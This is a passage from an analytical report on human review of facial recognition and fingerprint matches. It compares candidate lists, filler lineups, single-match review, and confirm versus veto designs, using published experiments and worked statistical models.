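In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the number of candidates. Lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms (picks of the wrong person), fewer correct picks, lower confidence and slower answers, among both inexperienced and experienced reviewers. The size of the effect depended on the operational context. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) adds that the reviewers in one of the experiments were face examiners for the Australian government who saw lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces.

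Some of this loss would occur even if a reviewer compared the hundredth face as carefully as the first. Take the passport officers who checked students at their desks in Sydney and accepted 94% of valid photographs and 14% of fraudulent ones. If they applied the same standard to ten unrelated faces, they would accept at least one of them on 78% of lists:

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

To keep false alarms at 14% per list, reviewers would have to accept each wrong face only 1.5% of the time on a list of ten, and 0.15% of the time on a list of 100. If their sensitivity stayed the same, at a d′ of about 2.6, the share of true matches they accepted would fall from 94% to about two-thirds on a list of ten and little more than a third on a list of 100. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of length because it treats every wrong face as equally tempting, while candidates near the bottom of a list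 usually resemble the probe less than those at the top.

Heyer and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to come quickly and errors late. They infer that people first search for a convincing match and guess if they don't find one. When the target is not on the list, an accurate reviewer's search should always fail, so guessing a face instead of answering "none" causes a false alarm. A pick made after a long search deserves less trust than a quick one, although the pattern may also arise because difficult probes take longer and cause more errors.

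People often pick somebody even from a short list of faces that are not especially alike. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 adults in the United States compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three men they were told a face recognition program had found. The researchers had actually found the men through a reverse image search and presumed them innocent. Students in a pilot study had given the three faces average similarity ratings of 2.95 to 3.73 out of 7. In the main study, 73.8% of participants picked one of the men as the robber. In a second task with other faces, 56.8% picked somebody.

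These percentages are weak evidence of how often real reviewers would err, because the participants were not professionals and each task used only one probe and three candidates. The instructions may also have encouraged people to choose by presenting the candidates as possible matches, though a real candidate list does the same.

### Rank as advice

A ranked list shows the reviewer which candidate the algorithm ranked as the most likely match. The first position works somewhat like the label "same" on a single pair, and the last position like the label "different". A reviewer may look longer at the first candidate or accept it on weaker evidence.

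Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested how well fingerprint examiners choose from a list. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. Dror and Wertheim added test cases to the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. The test cases used 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 prints. The researchers placed the true match first, near the top, near the bottom or last, or left it out. They gave different versions of each list to different examiners. The examiners had to judge every print on a list as a match, a non-match or inconclusive, even after they had found a match. They made 55,200 comparisons on 3,680 lists.

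When the true match was on the list, examiners missed it about as often in each position:

| Position of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second of 10, or third of 20 | 28.3% |
| Eighth of 10, or fifteenth of 20 | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Yet *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), the published article on the experiment, states that the position of the match affected how often examiners missed it. That claim depends on a further analysis of comparison times. Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first. They also made more errors when they compared quickly, and in these quick comparisons they were more likely to miss the match if it was not first.

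The effect on time is convincing because the researchers changed nothing about the print except its position. The effect on misses is less certain because they did not control how long examiners looked. An examiner who is tired or has given up on a poor mark may look only briefly and also miss the match.

Quick decisions were thus associated with errors in Dror and Wertheim's study, but with accuracy in Heyer and colleagues' experiments. The two studies timed different things. Heyer and colleagues timed people's answers for a whole list, where a long time can mean that no face stood out. Dror and Wertheim timed the comparison of one pair of prints, where a long time can mean that the person looked carefully.

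Examiners made only 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons. In 37 of these, the examiner marked more than one print on the same list as a match, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The other 12 were still concentrated in the first two positions, and a few occurred on lists that had the true match further down. Dror and Wertheim argue that position must have caused these errors, because an examiner going by similarity would have chosen the true match. But the wrong prints near the top were probably also the closest lookalikes, since the researchers describe moving only the true match. The examiners also judged each print separately, so they could have mistaken a lookalike for a match before they reached the right print.

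Two further experiments gave mixed results. In one, the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and examiners missed more true matches on those. Shuffling also gave the true matches lower scores on average, so rank, score or both could explain the extra misses. In an analysis that combined shuffled and unshuffled lists, false identifications again clustered near the top. In the last experiment, neither shuffling nor the position of the match had a significant overall effect on misses, and position did not affect comparison times. Together, the experiments suggest that rank can change how much attention examiners give a candidate, but they do not establish how often this changes the final decision.

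List length did not significantly affect misses in any of the three fingerprint experiments, though the increase from 10 to 20 prints was much smaller than the increase from 10 to 100 faces. Requiring participants to judge every print may also have helped, because it gave them less opportunity to search for something that stood out and then guess.

Similarity scores can influence reviewers in the same way as rank. In the 2025 study with the armed robber, each of the three faces had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On average, participants rated a face's similarity to the robber 4.21 out of 7 when its score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84. The paper's summary does not report a similar effect of scores on the final choice. In the second task, each candidate came with a random biographical detail, and participants most often picked the man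 who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. Many participants seem to have paid little attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

An agency could hide ranks and scores, but reviewers would then lose useful information. Noyes and Hill describe an evaluation of South Wales Police searches in which the operator-confirmed match ranked first 60% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time. The first candidate was therefore about 18 times as likely to be the match as an average candidate in positions two to ten, so reviewers who spend more time on the top of the list are usually looking where the match is.

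### True matches below the top rank

In the same evaluation, operators used a list to find matches they would have missed if they had seen only the top candidate. South Wales Police searched about 45,000 custody photographs and gave the operator a list of 200 candidates. The software rejected 60% of the pictures officers submitted for poor quality. Of the remaining searches, 73% led to a possible match that an operator confirmed. In every 100 of these searches, about 44 of the confirmed matches were ranked first, 22 were ranked second to tenth, and seven were ranked lower. Showing only the top candidate would therefore have missed 29 of the 73 matches, while a list of ten would have missed seven.

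Nobody independently checked whether the operators chose correctly. If they favoured the first candidate because it was listed first, the 60% figure is too high and the advantage of the list is larger than it seems. If they picked lookalikes from further down, the advantage is smaller than it seems.

A list of candidates adds fewer correct matches when the pictures are clearer or the algorithm is better. Noyes and Hill also report tests by Ranjan and colleagues (2018) of an algorithm that searched galleries of over a million uncontrolled photographs. It ranked the right person first in more than 95% of searches in five of the six tests and in 90.8% in the sixth. The right person was in the top ten in more than 98% of searches. A list of ten would therefore have included the right person in only a few more searches per hundred than the top match alone, or about seven more in the sixth test.

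A longer list finds more people only if it adds more true matches than reviewers miss because the choice is harder. The imaginary reviewer from the earlier calculation accepts 94% of true matches when shown one candidate, but picks out only about 67% of those that appear in a list of ten. If the algorithm ranks the right person first 60% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time, as in South Wales, single-match review finds 56% of people and the list finds 60%. If those rates are 95% and 98%, single-match review finds 89% and the list only 66%. The exact numbers depend on the simplified model, but they show why a list that helps with blurred CCTV pictures could do harm with good passport photographs.

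A longer list also puts more innocent people at risk. In the Robert Williams case, his photograph ranked ninth, so an analyst who saw only the top candidate could not have picked him, but might have accepted the stranger ranked first instead.

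## Which design is more accurate when the two are compared directly?

A fair comparison has to show people the same faces in both designs. The studies of single pairs and the studies of candidate lists used different faces, and those on the lists were usually much closer lookalikes, so comparing their results cannot show which design is more accurate. Few experiments use the same faces in both designs, and those that do borrow a method from police work with eyewitnesses.

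Police can show a witness a suspect alone, in a *showup*, or in a *lineup* with several *fillers*, people they already know are innocent. If the witness picks a filler, police know the choice is wrong and don't arrest that person. The *filler-control method* applies the same idea to photographs, fingerprints and other evidence. An examiner compares the crime scene sample with one sample from the suspect and several from fillers, without knowing which is the suspect's.

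The main experiment on faces is Yuen's (2024) master's thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, *Face Matching Lineups*, which compared a single mugshot with a six-face lineup. Yuen knew of no earlier experiment that had tested the two against each other, but there was at least one small one. *Defendant-Culprit Matching*, a conference poster by Lauher, Moody and colleagues (2017), reported that fillers reduced false identifications when people compared a defendant with a video of the culprit. Yuen's thesis does not seem to have led to a journal article or a follow-up, so much of the evidence on faces comes from one unpublished study.

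### One mugshot against six

Yuen had 541 psychology students play a criminal investigator online. Each student saw 28 stills from staged crime videos, 14 next to one mugshot and 14 next to six. The perpetrator's mugshot was included half the time. Students had no time limit and could always answer that no mugshot matched. They knew that each lineup contained only one suspect, but not which face it was. They saw no machine verdict that could influence them, so the experiment tests the layout alone.

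The lineups came from an earlier study, in which research assistants looked for fillers who generally resembled the perpetrator and fitted a description of them. When the perpetrator was absent, all six faces were fillers, and Yuen did not name any of them as the suspect. Each of these six faces also served as the single mugshot in the other design, so both designs used the same innocent people.

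| | One mugshot | Six-face lineup |
|---|---|---|
| *Perpetrator shown* | | |
| Picked the perpetrator | 83% | 65% |
| Picked a filler | not possible | about 22% |
| Answered "no match" | 17% | 13% |
| *Perpetrator not shown* | | |
| Picked somebody | 20% | 59% |
| Answered "no match" | 80% | 41% |

Students were right more often with one mugshot (81% of trials) than with six (53%). This measure counts every wrong pick as equally bad, but most wrong picks in a lineup fall on people who are in no danger from being picked. A fair comparison requires knowing how many of those wrong picks would have fallen on an innocent suspect.

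### How many wrong picks land on the suspect?

Because no filler was named as the suspect, Yuen had to estimate this, and did so in two ways.

The *nominal-size correction* divides the rate of wrong picks by the number of faces in the lineup. If students picked somebody from 59% of the lineups without the perpetrator, and each of the six faces was equally likely to be picked, an innocent suspect would be picked about 10% of the time (59% ÷ 6).

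Picks are rarely spread so evenly. In many lineups, a couple of faces look something like the perpetrator and the rest can be dismissed at a glance. The *effective-size correction* therefore divides by the number of plausible faces. Yuen used a formula by Tredoux, which squares each face's share of the picks, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. Six equal shares give an effective size of 6. If one face gets half of the picks and the other five get a tenth each, the effective size is 1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3. Yuen's lineups had an average effective size of 2.89, ranging from 1.42 to 5.01, even though the people who built them had tried to make them fair.

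The choice of correction decides which design wins on positive predictive value:

| Design and assumption | Innocent suspect picked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| One mugshot | 20% | 82% |
| Lineup, all six faces equally tempting | 10% | 85% |
| Lineup, suspect is one of the plausible faces | 23% | 74% |
| Lineup, every wrong pick counts | 59% | 54% |

All the differences from the single mugshot were statistically significant. Yuen had predicted the 85% result, but the gain is small. Yuen concludes that a lineup beats a single mugshot only if it is perfectly fair. Someone who becomes a suspect because they look like the person on camera will usually be one of the plausible faces.

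This conclusion may slightly underrate the lineup. The 20% for single mugshots is an average over all six fillers, including implausible ones, whereas the 23% assumes an innocent suspect who looks plausible. A plausible face would presumably attract more false matches when shown alone. If the implausible faces were never accepted, the plausible ones must have been accepted about 40% of the time. The true figure for plausible faces is probably between 20% and 40%, but Yuen does not report it. The 10% estimate can be compared directly with the 20%, because a suspect drawn at random from the six receives one-sixth of the picks on average, even when the lineup is unfair. So the lineup did protect an average innocent person better than a single mugshot did, but whether it would do the same for a close lookalike is still unknown.

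The effective-size correction can also understate the lineup's risk. In the example above, where one face drew half of the picks, dividing 59% by 3.3 gives a risk of 18%, but the real risk to the person with that face is 30%.

Yuen's reanalysis of three older experiments, in which people matched a face against ten photographs, shows how much the correction matters. Positive predictive values were 70 to 77% when every wrong pick in a lineup without the target counted as a false identification, and 95 to 97% when the number of those picks was divided by ten. The participants' decisions were the same in both calculations, and the increase came only from Yuen's assumption that nine of the ten faces belonged to fillers.

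### What the lineup costs

Even on the kindest assumption, the lineup found fewer perpetrators. It lowered the rate of correct picks by 18 percentage points and the rate of innocent-suspect picks by 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often suspects are guilty before the comparison and on how much worse it is to accuse an innocent person than to miss a guilty one. With Yuen's rates, the lineup is the better choice when

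(share of innocent suspects × 0.10) × cost of a false accusation > (share of guilty suspects × 0.18) × cost of a miss

If half the suspects are guilty, the lineup is better only if a false accusation counts as at least 1.8 misses. If one suspect in ten is guilty, the lineup is better even when a false accusation counts as only a fifth of a miss. If nine in ten are guilty, a false accusation must count as about 16 misses. Yuen cites the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, the lineup is better until about 85% of suspects are guilty. Yuen thinks that few suspects found through video are likely to be guilty at this stage, since police often have nothing against them except a resemblance. These figures all use the 10% estimate. With the 23% estimate, the lineup leads to both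 more false accusations and more misses.

Lineups are also worse at clearing suspects. When students answered "no match" to a single mugshot, they were right 84% of the time, against 78% for a lineup. When they rated their confidence at 90 or more out of 100, the figures were 92.4% and 77.7%. Confidence barely predicted whether a lineup rejection was correct, probably because it is unclear what the person is confident about. Someone who rejects six faces may be sure about five and have doubts about the sixth, who could be the suspect.

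Similar losses occur with eyewitnesses. Iowa State University's *Better eyewitness lineup improves accuracy, detecting innocence* estimates that witnesses pick a filler in 24% of lineups and reject the whole lineup in 35%. In both cases, investigators learn little about the suspect. The *rule-out procedure* is meant to recover that information. After the first decision, the witness or reviewer rates how sure they are that each face they did not pick is *not* the culprit. The police then check the suspect's rating.

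Yuen added this rule-out step to every lineup and compared the three methods by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the answers separate guilty from innocent suspects across all levels of confidence. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, single mugshots scored 0.85, lineups 0.79, and lineups with the rule-out step 0.83. Yuen treated each filler in turn as the innocent suspect, so the single mugshot's lead does not depend on assuming that suspects are unusually plausible. The rule-out step closed most of the gap, but it requires a reviewer to rate five or six faces per case instead of giving one answer. Confident rule-outs were right 86.1% of the time.

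### The same picks, three different risks

A simple model shows where these differences come from. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how similar each face is to the probe. These impressions average 2 for true matches and 0 for other faces, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so sensitivity (d′) is 2. The reviewer says "match" only if the similarity is at least 1, a neutral criterion halfway between the averages (c = 0 in the formula given earlier). Impressions of different faces are independent, and half of all cases contain a true match.

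A reviewer shown one face accepts 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones, so the positive predictive value is 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.16) = 84%.

With six faces, the reviewer picks the most similar one, provided that it reaches 1. A true match now has to pass the threshold and also beat five other faces:

P(correct pick) = ∫₁^∞ φ(x − 2) Φ(x)⁵ dx ≈ 0.73

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong face seems less similar than x. When there is no true match, at least one of the six faces reaches the threshold in 1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65% of cases. If one face is the suspect and the other five are known fillers, the reviewer picks the suspect in a sixth of those cases, or 11% of all cases without a true match. The positive predictive value is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.11) ≈ 87%, slightly higher than with one face.

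Now suppose the six faces are a machine's candidate list. The reviewer sees the same kind of screen and makes the same picks, but none of the six is known to be innocent, so every wrong pick can make someone a suspect. These wrong picks include all of the 65%, plus the 21% of target-present lists from which the reviewer picks a wrong face. The value falls to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.65 + 0.21) ≈ 46%.

Yuen's results are much the same. The 54% for "every wrong pick counts" includes only wrong picks from lineups without the perpetrator. Adding the 22% of wrong picks from lineups with the perpetrator lowers the figure to 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.59 + 0.22) ≈ 45%.

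A stricter criterion affects the three cases differently:

| Similarity required | One face: found / value | One suspect, five fillers: found / value | Six candidates: found / value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% / 84% | 73% / 87% | 73% / 46% |
| 1.5 | 69% / 91% | 64% / 92% | 64% / 57% |
| 2.0 | 50% / 96% | 48% / 96% | 48% / 71% |
| 2.5 | 31% / 98% | 31% / 98% | 31% / 83% |

("Found" is the share of true matches that the reviewer picks, and "value" is the positive predictive value.)

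With a strict threshold, the lineup and the single face perform almost identically, because the fillers rarely reach it. A stricter threshold improves the candidate list most, but the list starts far behind. The reviewer has to require a similarity of about 2.5 for a pick from the list to be about as trustworthy as a "yes" to one face at the neutral criterion, which means finding 31% of the true matches instead of 84%.

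In the model, reviewers who see only one face could also get the lineup's benefit by applying a stricter standard. A reviewer who requires a similarity of 1.24 instead of 1 wrongly accepts 11% of innocent suspects, the same as with the lineup, but finds 78% of true matches, five percentage points more. Yuen's data are consistent with this. Students' most confident matches to a single mugshot were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 85% for all lineup picks and, under the most favorable assumption, 91.7% for the most confident lineup picks. An agency could therefore leave out the fillers and act only on confident matches. This works only if reviewers can keep to a strict standard when they know who the suspect is, which the lineup doesn't require.

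All these values depend on how common true matches are. If only one case in ten contains a true match, the neutral reviewer's positive predictive value is 37% with one face, 43% with a suspect among fillers and 11% with six candidates, or about eight wrong picks for every correct one. Requiring a similarity of 2 raises the first two values to 71% and the third to 28%.

These figures are illustrative. Real candidates are not independent, since a probe with an ordinary face will bring up several good lookalikes and an unusual one may bring up none. The model also gives both designs the same chance of containing the true match, although a list of six is more likely to contain it than a single candidate.

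### Do fillers sharpen the comparison or just absorb mistakes?

Researchers who study eyewitnesses mostly agree that lineups are better than showups, but they disagree about why. Some say that fillers help witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent, while others say that fillers only draw some mistaken choices away from innocent suspects.

The first view, Wixted and Mickes's theory of *diagnostic feature detection*, predicts that comparison raises sensitivity. Suppose a witness remembers a young man with a beard. If shown one bearded young man, the witness may give the beard too much weight. If shown six, the witness can see that the beard doesn't distinguish them and concentrate on features that differ, such as the shape of the eyes. Colloff and Wixted argue in *Why are lineups better than showups?* that this is why lineups work. In an experiment with 19,414 participants, Carlson, Hemby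 and colleagues found that lineups led to better discrimination than showups, as the theory predicts.

How people would do this is less clear. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 100 students as they tried to recognise faces they had seen earlier. In some lineups, the researchers edited the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six faces, which made that feature useless for telling them apart. Students did not look at it any less, and those who looked more at the useful features were no more accurate. That counts against the idea that people visibly shift their attention, though they may discount a feature without looking away from it. Every lineup contained the target, and students had to pick somebody, so the study can't show whether shared features help people reject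 a lineup.

In the rival account, *filler siphoning*, fillers draw some picks away from the suspect, which requires no improvement in sensitivity. An innocent suspect resembles the culprit about as well as the fillers do, so the fillers take most of the wrong picks. A guilty suspect usually resembles the culprit best and so loses fewer picks to the fillers. Smith and colleagues, who proposed this "differential" siphoning in 2017, found 62% correct and 42% false identifications with showups, compared with 68% and 10% with lineups.

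Yuen's results favour siphoning over feature detection. With a lineup, students rejected innocent people less often and the ROC curves were worse. But Yuen also sees a problem for differential siphoning, because fillers reduced identifications of the guilty by 18 percentage points and of the innocent by only 10. Positive predictive value, however, depends on proportional reductions, not percentage-point differences. Identifications fell by about a fifth for the guilty and by half for the innocent, as differential siphoning predicts.

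In the model from the worked example, Yuen's rates for single mugshots give a d′ of about 1.8. Suppose that students could tell the perpetrator from other people equally well in a lineup, and that their criterion was just strict enough to produce the observed 59% of picks from lineups without the perpetrator. When the perpetrator was present, they should then have picked the perpetrator 65% of the time, a filler 23% and nobody 11%. The actual figures were 65%, 22% and 13%. The fit is closer than one would expect from such a crude model, which treats all fillers as equally tempting, but it suggests that fillers drew some of the picks without making the perpetrator easier or harder to recognize.

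### Why results from memory may not carry over

An eyewitness compares a face with a fading memory, while a reviewer can look back and forth between both pictures on the screen. This could make fillers less useful in two ways.

First, a reviewer needs less help than a witness in working out which features matter, because the reviewer can check the ears, hairline and nose against the probe image without any fillers. A witness may remember little more than the culprit's beard, so seeing other bearded men is informative.

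Second, when people already do well with a single face, adding fillers can draw away more correct identifications and fewer false ones. With a single face, Yuen's students had rates of 83% for correct identifications and 20% for false ones, compared with 62% and 42% for Smith and colleagues' witnesses. This contrast does not always hold. Yuen also cites a 2003 review of eyewitness studies in which false identifications averaged 23% for showups and 10% for lineups, almost the same as in the face-matching experiment.

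The two tasks also use different fillers. For a witness, police can choose people who fit the description but otherwise look different from the suspect. Pennekamp and colleagues cite several studies in which such fillers worked better than close lookalikes, because witnesses picked them instead of a guilty suspect less often. A machine instead selects the faces closest to the probe.

In real investigations, however, fillers may draw more mistaken matches away from the suspect than they did in Yuen's experiment. A reviewer who knows that the suspect has a record, or that the machine gave a high score, is more likely to see a match. In a lineup, the reviewer doesn't know which face that information belongs to. The students had no such information, so the experiment could not measure this effect, which may be the lineup's main advantage.

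### Fillers in fingerprint comparison

Fingerprint research has tested that advantage. Quigley-McBride and Wells presented the idea in a poster, *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (2017), and published experiments with untrained people in 2018. As Yuen describes them, fillers reduced false matches to the suspect's print, but also reduced correct matches slightly. False matches to the suspect's print fell because people mistakenly chose fillers instead, not because they said "no match" more often. Incriminating information about the case increased false matches when people saw the suspect's print alone, but not when they saw it in a lineup with fillers.

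Quigley-McBride repeated the study in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020) and again found that fillers protected innocent suspects from suggestive information. A second experiment used lineups only for verification, when another examiner checks an existing match. This approach also reduced incorrect matches and would require a laboratory to build far fewer lineups.

A later study, *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), found larger drawbacks in two experiments. Students compared a crime scene print with either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print and three fillers. Each student judged eight cases after a short training video.

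| | One print | Suspect and three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| *347 undergraduates* | | |
| Matched the guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Matched the innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| *105 forensic science students* | | |
| Matched the guilty suspect | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched the innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |

These rates imply that fillers raised the positive predictive value from 65% to 74% among the undergraduates and from 69% to 82% among the forensic science students. But correct "no match" answers fell from 64.3% to 26.7% among the undergraduates and from 70.1% to 37.2% among the forensic science students. As with Yuen's faces, fillers made a match to the suspect more informative but a failure to match less so.

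The experiments may make the lineup look better than it is. When there was no true match, undergraduates picked one of the four prints 73.3% of the time, an average of about 18% per print. They picked the innocent suspect's print 13.2% of the time, so they chose the average filler more often than the suspect. After a database search, they would more likely choose the suspect more often, because the search selects people whose prints are a close match.

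Students who saw four prints were overconfident by 28 percentage points when they declared a match, while those who saw one print were hardly overconfident. The researchers had expected fillers to correct overconfidence, since anyone who picked a filler learned at once that they were wrong, but this feedback did not reduce overconfidence over the eight trials. They suggest that fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks. However, their measure includes confident picks of fillers, which would harm nobody. When undergraduates picked the suspect with more than 90% confidence, they were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without.

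Professionals make far fewer errors, so fewer can land on fillers. Kukucka, Dror and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, tested 43 experienced examiners. With fillers, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and called more comparisons inconclusive. Errors were rare in both designs, but examiners occasionally picked a filler, which revealed a mistake that would have gone unnoticed with a single print. Laboratories may value catching these mistakes more than the change in accuracy, because in ordinary casework they seldom find out that a match was wrong.

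A proposal by Guyll and Madon, described in the 2025 fingerprint study, might expose errors without making the comparison harder. Examiners would receive two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair whose answer the laboratory knows, without being told which is which. They would judge each pair on its own, so no other print would compete with the true match. Nobody had tested the proposal when the study came out.

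### Why a candidate list is not a lineup

Yuen's lineup and a short candidate list look nearly the same on screen, but the lineup protects an innocent suspect in a way the list doesn't. The police decided beforehand that only the suspect's face could lead to an arrest. The other faces are fillers, so mistakenly picking one doesn't lead to an arrest, and adding more of them lowers the risk to the suspect. A candidate list has no fillers, so each added candidate is another person at risk.

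An agency that wants the protection of a lineup therefore has to add it after the search. Once the first reviewer has chosen a candidate, a second reviewer can compare the probe with that candidate and a set of known fillers. Yuen recommends lineups for this verification step and notes that if the second reviewer picks somebody else, that is some evidence of the candidate's innocence. The other candidates from the original search cannot serve as fillers, because any of them might be the culprit.

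Suitable fillers are hard to find, and police face the same problem when they put a machine-selected suspect in a lineup for a witness. The machine chose the suspect from perhaps millions of faces for looking like the probe, so fillers from a smaller collection will look less like it. Huang, in *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, used an algorithm to build fingerprint lineups from about 1,900 prints. An expert examiner had to study the prints with some care, but Huang found it hard to make lineups that would really challenge an expert and concluded that this takes a very large database. For faces, Yuen reports Wells's suggestion to run the probe through a face recognition system in a different region and use the people it returns, assuming they were too far away to have committed the crime. If the other database is as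 large, these fillers should look about as much like the probe as the suspect does. Someone would have to check where those people actually were, and Yuen says researchers do not yet know whether the method works.

Even a fair lineup can't make up for a poor image. *Comparing the Defendant to Images of the Culprit* (2017) proposes showing the culprit's image to people who know nothing about the case and counting how many pick the defendant from a lineup that includes fillers. With clear images, the result could be strong evidence even when the group was far from unanimous. But it added little to what was already known about whether the defendant was the culprit when viewing conditions were poor.

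## Does it matter whether the system waits for a yes or acts unless told no?

Confirm and veto designs should give the same results if the reviewer looks at every pair and answers in time. But reviewers get busy, run out of time or lose interest, and when they don't answer, a veto design acts on the match while a confirm design does not. None of the face and fingerprint experiments described so far tested a veto design, so this report has no direct comparison of the two in biometric matching. The evidence comes from pilots, drone operators and people who check data extracted by AI.

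### Levels of automation

Human-factors engineers place both designs on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce the levels in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The last column of the table below applies them to identification.

| Level | What the computer does | Review design |
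|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Unaided comparison |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Selection |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Confirm |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | |
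| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | |

Engineers call level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*. The scale ranks systems by how much the computer does, which predicts accuracy poorly. Choosing among several matches leaves more to the person than confirming one does, yet Yuen's students were right less often with six faces than with one.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and noted that a system can automate each part to a different degree. A face search automates most of the first two parts in all three designs. Selection leaves more of the choice to the reviewer than the confirm and veto designs do, and those two differ only in how the action is carried out.

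### What silence does

In the earlier example, a live camera raises five true alerts and 30 false ones. Suppose the reviewer judges faces as accurately as the Sydney passport officers but leaves a fifth of the alerts unreviewed.

| | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert reviewed, either design | 4.7 | 4.2 | 53% |
| A fifth not reviewed, confirm | 3.8 | 3.4 | 53% |
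| A fifth not reviewed, veto | 4.8 | 9.4 | 34% |

Neglect makes the confirm design miss more people on the watchlist, but the matches it does pass on are as trustworthy as before. Under the veto design, the unreviewed alerts all go through, one true and six false. The choice between the designs therefore comes down to what should happen to a proposal that nobody has looked at. Acting on it is better when

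share of true proposals × cost of a missed match > share of false proposals × cost of a false match

Here, a missed match would have to be more than six times as bad as a false one. The formula leaves out the reviewer's skill because it covers only proposals the reviewer never judged. It assumes that people look equally carefully in both designs and don't click "yes" without looking. A reviewer who does that in a confirm design lets through the same false matches as one who ignores a veto screen.

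A reviewer also has to veto a match before a deadline, whereas a proposal that needs confirmation can wait in a queue. The deadline may affect how reviewers judge even the pairs they look at, since people in Hua and colleagues' experiment relied more on the machine when they had less time to view the faces.

If the deadline is too short, the reviewer may be unable to use the veto. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight works only if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own actions and intends to reduce the risk. They give a broken stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", a choice that makes no difference. A ten-minute window to veto a match would be another if the match arrived when nobody was on shift. They also count reversing a faulty decision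 as oversight, so a late veto can still be useful for discarding a name, although it cannot undo an arrest.

Silence is also hard to interpret afterwards. A log from a confirm design at least shows that somebody answered. In a veto design, an unanswered proposal may mean that the reviewer agreed, couldn't decide or was away from the desk, so an agency can't use its own records to find out how well its reviewers judge matches.

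### Pilots and drone operators

People can still miss a problem when the system needs their consent to act. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, gave 30 Boeing 757 pilots eight descent scenarios. In each, an instruction from air traffic control either contained incompatible goals or led the aircraft's automation to do something inappropriate. The pilots could have refused, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure. They missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected.

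*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots often don't notice, because they check only for the changes they expect. A person reviewing a face match can at least see both faces, but may not know what will happen if they click "yes". The same click might open an inquiry in one police force and send officers to stop someone in another.

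Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their experiment can't show whether pilots would have missed more conflicts with a veto. A 1999 simulator study that Olson describes gives some reason to think they would have. In that study, a system automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control into the aircraft's computers. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering an instruction by hand presumably makes a pilot read it, and a veto design removes a similar step by not requiring consent.

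Experiments with drones have compared levels of automation more directly. Cummings and Mitchell report that Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) studied people supervising up to four drones and found that management by consent, in which the system waits for approval, had significant advantages over manual control. Results for management by exception, in which the system acts unless the person objects, were mixed. Consent gave the best performance in that study, but a follow-up in 2004 found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell object that both studies applied a single level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which part mattered.

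Their own experiment varied only the mission tasks. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after showing a veto box for up to 30 seconds. At the other levels, people armed and fired them. Now and then, a chat message took a target off the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on it.

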